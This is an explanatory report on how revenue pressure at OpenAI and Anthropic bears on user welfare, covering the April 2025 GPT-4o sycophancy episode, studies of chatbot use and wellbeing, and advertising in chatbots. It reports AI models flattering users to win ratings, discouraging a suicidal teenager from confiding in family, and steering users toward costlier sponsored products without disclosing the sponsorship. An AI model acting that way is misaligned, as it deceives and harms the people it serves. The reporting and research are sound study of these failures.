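# Incentives inside AI labs: user welfare, revenue, and what could align them

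## The companies, their income and the people whose incentives matter

A frontier developer, also called an AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the two best-known companies that do only this. Google DeepMind is part of Google, Meta builds its models alongside Facebook and Instagram, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their mission is to benefit humanity, and both need enormous sums of money to pursue it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and that 330 million of them ask it about their health (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). OpenAI's staff decide how ChatGPT answers those questions, and the company has to find tens of billions of dollars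 a year.

### Where the money comes from

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, while a minority pay a monthly fee for stronger models and higher limits. Businesses buy accounts for their staff, and programmers who build the models into their own software pay by the volume of text processed. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Brockman said in November that business customers bring in most of OpenAI's revenue. The people who made ChatGPT famous are therefore largely different from the customers who fund it.

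OpenAI also began to sell advertising in 2026. Brockman puts its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2 billion to $3 billion. The upper figure may be too high, because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reached it by multiplying the $8.2 million that advertisers spent on Cyber Monday, a peak shopping day, by 365. Even at $3 billion, advertising would be about 6% of the company's revenue.

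The main cost is compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Brockman describes OpenAI as a simple business that rents, buys and builds compute and resells it at a profit. On that description, free users cost the company money until they subscribe, see an advertisement or persuade an employer to buy.

An AI lab inside a larger company can lose money for years without having to convince an outside lender. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits, and xAI can draw on SpaceX's money. But the staff of such a lab answer to a parent with older products to protect. SpaceX also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to the investors' site inter.capital. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

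### Incentive and intention

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive to a person, whatever that person intends. For example, a product manager might have to decide whether a chatbot should suggest that a lonely user log off and call a friend. She wants the user to do well, but her bonus depends on how many subscribers renew. She may well make the kind choice, but each time it hurts her bonus, and a colleague who chooses otherwise will have better renewal numbers and may get the promotion. Incentives can therefore change what a company does by changing who ends up in charge, even if nobody changes their mind. The reward doesn't have to be money. A researcher may care more about getting enough compute for an experiment, or credit for the result.

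A company with sincere leaders may therefore still treat users badly, and a bad incentive doesn't prove that anyone has given in to it. Brockman himself distinguished between facing a bad incentive and giving in to it in a memo to staff on 3 December 2026. He told them to accept the pressures that come with a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission", as quoted from Bloomberg's report in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). He assumed that harmful pressures would arise.

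### Four groups with different rewards

Researchers design and train the models, and some of them study the models' dangers. They depend on the company for compute, since few experiments at the frontier are possible without it, but they have some leverage over their managers because rival labs want to hire them. Product staff turn a model into something people use. Managers can easily judge them by subscriptions sold or users who return, because these results show up quickly.

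Executives have to bring in money and answer for missed targets, sometimes at short notice. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, Brockman called Denise Dresser, who had been OpenAI's chief revenue officer for eight months, in August to tell her that her time at the company was ending.

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and investors supply capital in the hope of a return. They form one group here because directors in an ordinary company answer to the shareholders. This grouping fits Anthropic less well because it is a public benefit corporation, which must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this duty.

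The groups overlap, since employees who own shares are also investors. Brockman, a co-founder, now oversees more than half of OpenAI, including both product and revenue, so the executive responsible for sales also directs the people who decide what ChatGPT does. Statements about what "OpenAI wants" usually leave unclear who at OpenAI wants it, and executives do not always get their way. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a case in which staff prevailed over Brockman.

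### The size of the financial pressure

OpenAI is still private, and outsiders learn its figures through leaks and interviews, several of which Lichtenberg collected in December. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in a prospectus, which a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results for July to September, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) took the payments due soonest from the final prospectus.

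| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $50bn a year at the November 2026 rate | $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68bn a year |
| Recent growth | Roughly none in two months | 47% in the quarter, after about 144% in the one before |
| Profit or loss | On track to burn $45bn in cash in 2026 | Operating loss of $567m in the quarter, after a $974m profit in the one before |
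| Commitments to spend | No public filing | $895.4bn, mostly on compute and infrastructure |
| Share due by 30 September 2027 | No public filing | $70.7bn |
| Reported by | Lichtenberg | Nolan; Zinner |

OpenAI's quarterly revenue is nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and its cash burn is 80% above the $25 billion it planned in February. It therefore depends on new outside funding. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the company was struggling in early December to close a $20 billion funding round. At its 2026 burn rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

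In the memo of 3 December, Brockman told staff how to respond to this pressure. He wrote that OpenAI's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning future revenue that counts for less the later it arrives. He asked staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. Weekly users became, in his account, a "proxy metric" for revenue. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, highlights a line in which Brockman accepts that OpenAI will sometimes build for customers who can pay before it can serve everyone. OpenAI will keep its free and cheap tiers, as well as long-term bets such as drug development. Brockman gave the coming stock-market listing, and the scrutiny it brings, as his reason for the change.

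Anthropic's losses look worse than they are. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter came from convertible notes, debts that can turn into shares and that the accounts record as a larger liability as the company becomes more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year to the same cause and points out that cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The third-quarter operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million. It includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, a sum that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took from the amended filing.

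Short-term compute currently costs Anthropic much more than compute on multi-year contracts, so the company has signed very long and very large contracts, which are the main source of pressure on it. Its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The part due within a year is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, and salaries are extra. The commitments exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

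Anthropic can afford that part. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it expects to keep about $117 billion more from the shares it sold in November. On these figures, it doesn't have to squeeze its customers in 2027. But it can hardly pay the other $825 billion or so unless revenue keeps multiplying or investors put in a great deal more. Growth has slowed, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic has more time than OpenAI, which already has a gap to fill, but it needs to grow enough to cover a far larger sum.

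### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Much of Anthropic's capital comes from companies that sell it chips and computing capacity. When it listed, seven chip and computing companies bought $26.0 billion of its shares in a separate private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner counts five of the seven as existing suppliers, directly or through partners. After the offering, Amazon, which did not take part, held 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google, which both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, held 13.4%.

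Some of this money arrives only if conditions hold. Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion more, of which $20 billion depends on milestones, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service in ten years, according to inter.capital. AMD's money depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, a condition that bears more directly on commercial choices, according to the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure they create. That pressure may have eased, since $20 billion of conditional Google financing remained by the time of the listing, and Google's purchase of shares for about $10 billion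 cut that by half.

Under a different arrangement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for the rent on its chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the interest compounds quarterly. At 9%, a dollar of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56. Anthropic gets the chips before it has earned the money to rent them, but it will need later revenue or new capital to repay the debt.

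The suppliers' shares carry no vote on ordinary matters, so any influence they use runs through the contracts. Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a chip supplier that owns shares gains twice when Anthropic expands, from selling more chips and from its shares rising in value, so it has little reason to urge Anthropic to slow down.

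### Going public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Including the private sale to suppliers, the total was $119.5 billion. SpaceX had gone public that June, according to Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026).

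OpenAI has prepared to go public too, but has not yet done so. On 8 June it said it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It was then valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Three weeks later, a report suggested that its chief executive, Sam Altman, might wait until 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation (relayed in Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). In August Friar told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In a September interview, Altman ruled out 2026 for a different reason, the work that safety and alignment would require (covered in Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). On 8 December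 Brockman still called 2027 the most likely date.

Altman may have meant everything he said about safety and also wanted the higher price. Either would have been a reason to delay, so outsiders can't tell from the delay which mattered more. Many decisions at these companies are ambiguous in the same way. How much can outsiders infer about the pressures on people inside from what those people say, how the company pays them and when they leave? What could redirect those pressures toward the interests of users and the public?

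## User welfare, and how it differs from satisfaction, engagement and revenue

User welfare is how well a product serves a person's interests on reflection and over time. Satisfaction is how much the person likes the product when asked, for example in a rating after a chat. Engagement is how often and how long people use it, and revenue is what the company earns from its users. The four often rise together. A chatbot that explains a tax form well leaves its user better off, pleased, likely to return and perhaps willing to pay.

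User welfare, satisfaction, engagement and revenue can also diverge. Imagine a lonely man on the free plan who chats with ChatGPT for four hours every evening and gives each session top marks. If he would otherwise have sat in silence, the chats may be good for him. If he has stopped calling his sister, they probably aren't, but his ratings would be the same in both cases. A woman, also on the free plan, asks whether she can take two medicines together, gets the right answer within a minute and closes the app. A third person subscribed in January, lost interest in February and is still paying because they forgot to cancel.

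| | Welfare | Satisfaction | Engagement | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely man, free plan | Uncertain | High | High | None |
| One-minute question, free plan | High | High | Low | None |
| Forgotten subscription | Slightly negative | None | None | Steady |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so a company that maximises one of these quantities can't count on getting the others. Welfare is the hardest to measure, because someone has to ask users months later and estimate how they would have fared without the product. Companies therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. Brockman's December memo treated weekly users as a proxy for revenue. Product staff can read the same number as a proxy for usefulness, which is a different goal.

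### How a proxy metric enters a model

OpenAI described how it trains its models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

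Those weights can change a model's character without anyone choosing the change. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and open a café. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.66. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is how a weighted reward works.)

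OpenAI collects user approval through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and uses it both to shape the model and to evaluate it. Once a new version has passed internal tests, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which different users get different versions and staff compare thumbs, stated preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery, their feedback pushes the model toward flattery and then improves its results in the A/B test, so the test is a poor check for flattery.

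Users' ratings can be a misleading measure of their welfare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two universities, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a chat might leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that were not their own, or actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up to the moderately or severely risky ones more often than to the average chat.

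The ratings were well below average in chats where users had acted on Claude's words and often said they regretted it. They were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, usually without realising. A company can therefore use low ratings to find harm that users notice, but users may rate a chat highly when they don't notice the harm.

A reward system need not reproduce this bias in full. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people favour and supplies the reward in training. Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 risky prompts and used the preference model to pick the best. This selection did not much change how often answers were harmful. On those prompts, good design had offset the effect of raw ratings but not reversed it.

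### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on that April's update to the model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or bad for them.

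*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose between candidate versions of ChatGPT. A version that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, four employees said. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

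OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few colleagues' impressions, and they decided to launch. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and said it had launched because of positive signals from trial users.

OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it encouraged one user's idea for a café serving soggy cereal. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

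OpenAI's later account and the Times report differ on what staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If OpenAI is right, the company mainly lacked a measurement, but if the employees are right, some staff had correctly identified the problem and the company gave more weight to a metric. The second case is worse because a new test wouldn't by itself change how the company settles such disagreements.

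It is also unclear how much the daily return rate influenced the decision. In its explanation, OpenAI stresses that trial users liked the model, which is satisfaction. The Times reports that they also came back more, which is engagement, and that return rates had become an important measure for the product team by that April.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when A/B tests look good. But the version it restored, known as GG, was one of the versions Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, and GG remained the basis of the default chatbot until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August.

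### Daily use and users in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

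Reporters collected these cases, so they don't show how common the problem is, and some of these people might have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI's figures cover more users but don't rule out that possibility either. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people if the total number of users is the same. Altman attributed the serious problems to "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

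GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

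OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, replied that the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and watches return rates because they show that it is "useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable inference about someone who returns for help with a tax form. But HH had also brought people back daily, so a return rate can't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one. Extra warmth would probably have helped product staff reach the target, which came two months after the company had reduced ChatGPT's warmth for safety reasons. This doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering to reach the target, since faster or more accurate answers could also have added 5%.

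### What studies of users have measured

The clearest experimental evidence concerns people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

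In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of returning 13% higher.

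The experiment has two limitations. First, the researchers told the critical version to treat users' actions as unjustified, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the experiment compared praise with disapproval and included no neutral adviser. Second, nobody knew who had really been at fault in each quarrel. Two further experiments avoided the second problem by using imagined disputes in which the Reddit community had blamed the person concerned, and the effects were larger. The 11 models were tested between March and August 2025, so the 49% figure describes systems that developers have since replaced several times.

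Effects on wellbeing are much harder to find. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model from Meta to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, users grew sadder about parting from the chatbot, and those with warm versions were about 6 points sadder.

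The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health over a month. The estimate was zero, with a margin of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. More worryingly, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one more would show this pattern. They also conclude that ratings taken after a single chat, the kind developers commonly train on, overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

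Other trials also found little change on average. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games. After 21 days the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in their relationships. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested personal advice from GPT-4o on 2,302 people. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report that 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with it later said they had followed its advice. The figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The institute's trial found no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with casual conversation. Advice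 that most people follow without becoming better off may be harmless, but because people follow it so readily, bad advice would also have effects.

Heavy users do worse, though perhaps not because of the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), more emotionally dependent on it (0.10) and less sociable (−0.05). The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists those comparisons as registered in advance. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse.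 The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who began with intense use tended to keep it up, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, a link mostly explained by less time spent with others in person. The indirect associations were small, between −0.02 and −0.03 in standardised units. Later chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so it is unclear whether people withdrew because of the chatbot or turned to it because they had few people to see. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out by then.

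Some studies find that chatbots benefit users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger and better than watching YouTube. In another, students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without it. In a third, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot. The lonely man in the first example could thus be better off spending his evenings with ChatGPT than watching videos, but worse off than if he spent them with other people.

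These results don't support the claim that chatting with an AI for a few minutes a day harms the average adult. The evidence on people who talk for hours is weak because no trial has assigned anyone to do that. The experiments do show that developers can make a chatbot more appealing, and make people want to return to it, without making them better off.

### Whether competition protects users

An economist might reply that companies already have to look after their users to earn revenue, because people will leave a chatbot that serves them badly.

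This works well when customers can judge quality and switch easily. A software firm can run a model's code and, if it fails, send the next job to a competitor. Many other business customers can make similar checks. Ordinary users have some power too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. In April 2025, public complaints succeeded within three days after internal objections to HH had failed.

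Those complaints worked because the flattery was absurd enough to notice. The milder sycophancy of GG lasted for months. Many people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described a flattering chatbot as fair or objective, and someone who believes that has no reason to leave. The law has long required doctors and lawyers to act with loyalty and care because their clients can't easily check what they do, as Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out in proposing similar duties for AI that reads brain signals. People who ask a chatbot for advice are often in the same position as those clients, since they would have less need to ask if they could judge the answer themselves.

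Market discipline is even weaker when harm is delayed. If a year of heavy use gradually leaves someone with fewer friends, the loss won't appear in a two-week A/B test, and the person may never connect it with the chatbot. By then, leaving the chatbot may also hurt. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) treats changes to an AI companion as a risk in themselves, because users become attached to it. A user may therefore stay to avoid a loss rather than because they benefit. Forgotten subscriptions also escape market discipline, because the customer no longer notices them.

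Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers and so have no subscription to cancel. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write to the other person in their dispute. Among those who had read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Competition can penalise a company for improving welfare. When GPT-5 became safer and some users missed the old warmth, OpenAI responded by offering a choice of friendlier personalities and raising its target for daily use. Part of that response may have been good for users, since coldness is a defect in a chatbot that people confide in. But a developer that keeps its model cooler for users' long-term good risks losing them to a warmer rival, and those losses would come long before any benefit became visible.

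Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. The evidence supports them for personal advice, but their case is weaker for coding, because a broken program still fails even if the model flatters the user. The lonely man's long evenings on the free plan also cost OpenAI money, so it has little financial reason to prolong them unless he might subscribe or see advertisements.

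## Advertising in chatbots: the argument that income will override the rules

Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to prolong free chats, because every extra message is another chance to show an ad. The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the same week. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

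Hitzig doesn't consider ads immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run. She worries about what happens to a company's rules once it relies on the money. Her argument has five steps:

1. People confide in ChatGPT, partly because they believe it has no ulterior agenda.
2. Advertising rewards a company for using those confidences and for holding people's attention.
3. OpenAI will probably keep its rules in the first version of its ads.
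4. As the income grows, so will the pressure to loosen the rules.
5. The present rules are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI will do later.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published five principles for advertising on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Advertising must support the company's mission by making AI more accessible. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them and keeps them separate. It says advertisers never see conversations or buy users' data. Users can turn off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

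ChatGPT would show ads only to adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, and not near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. In its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI added that free users could opt out of ads by accepting fewer daily messages.

OpenAI argues that ads fund access for people who can't pay. In August it gave free users unlimited messages, though only on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, according to Newsring's *OpenAI anunță schimbări șocante* (2026). Hitzig accepts part of this argument, agreeing that ads can help keep powerful tools from going only to those who can afford them. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. But unlimited messages also give OpenAI unlimited places to put ads, so the change benefits its advertising business as well as its free users.

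### Confidences and attention

A search is usually a few words, while a person talking to a chatbot gives reasons and circumstances. OpenAI made the same point to advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), writing that ChatGPT's users "explain what they want to accomplish, what matters to them". This difference weakens one objection to Hitzig's starting point, which is that people have typed embarrassing questions into search engines for decades while Google sold ads beside the results.

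OpenAI can reply that what users confide never reaches advertisers, who learn only how many people saw or clicked an ad. This does protect users, since an insurer can't buy a list of people who fear they have cancer. But OpenAI's own system still processes the chats to earn money from them. A language model interprets the conversation and proposes suitable ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

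Ad revenue depends less on attention than Hitzig implies. By August, most campaigns used bids per click or bids optimised for outcomes such as a purchase. Under pay-per-click, four hours of chat without a click earn OpenAI nothing. It makes money by showing ads when users are most likely to act on them. If a lonely man mentions his sister's birthday, an ad for flowers might do him good. If he says that nobody could love him, an ad for an expensive dating service might exploit him, and he might click on either.

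OpenAI's rule about mental health should exclude the dating ad if its system recognises the topic. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether the system can do this across billions of highly personal queries.

### Ads beside an answer and ads inside it

OpenAI allows labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers but forbids sponsors from influencing the answers. For example, someone who asks for dinner party recipes may see a labelled ad for hot sauce below them. If the sponsor could influence the answer, the recipes themselves might call for that brand.

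In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers then asked participants which books the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of their guesses that were right, or zero if they had noticed no promotion.

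| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

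Placing sponsored books first in a chat had no clear advantage over placing them high in search results. When the chatbot argued for the books, people chose them more than twice as often, and labeling them as sponsored reduced this by so little that the difference could be chance. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is therefore far more valuable than its promise to label ads.

The experiment shows influence over choices, but not necessarily harm. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were no worse than the others. Participants who faced persuasion were about as willing as the rest to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points.

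The harm to users is easier to see when the sponsored product costs more. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

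The models told no detectable lies about the flights. But when a user asked to book with another airline and a model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it. Yet when the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money, Claude recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while the other models tested did so in at least 60%. Developers can evidently build a model that rarely recommends a harmful sponsor, but the same model may still often fail to disclose sponsorships.

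Telling a model to put the customer first is not a dependable safeguard. The instruction helped to some extent with most models, but GPT-5.1 still recommended the sponsored flight at rates often above 90%.

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them open, and found that this request cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. It only helps people who suspect something or compare prices by habit. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of people whose chatbot was persuading them without labels reported any bias. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 179 people, found that about half noticed no ads even when the chatbot carried a disclosure. Participants rated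 answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads.

These researchers all tested practices that OpenAI says it avoids, so their results aren't evidence that it has broken its rule. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI selects ads in a separate system from the one that writes replies, which is consistent with its promise. But outsiders can't confirm that the answers are unaffected, because they can't inspect how OpenAI trains the model. User feedback could also introduce commercial influence into the model without anyone ordering it. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) warns that nobody has found a way to keep sponsored content from biasing a model in this way.

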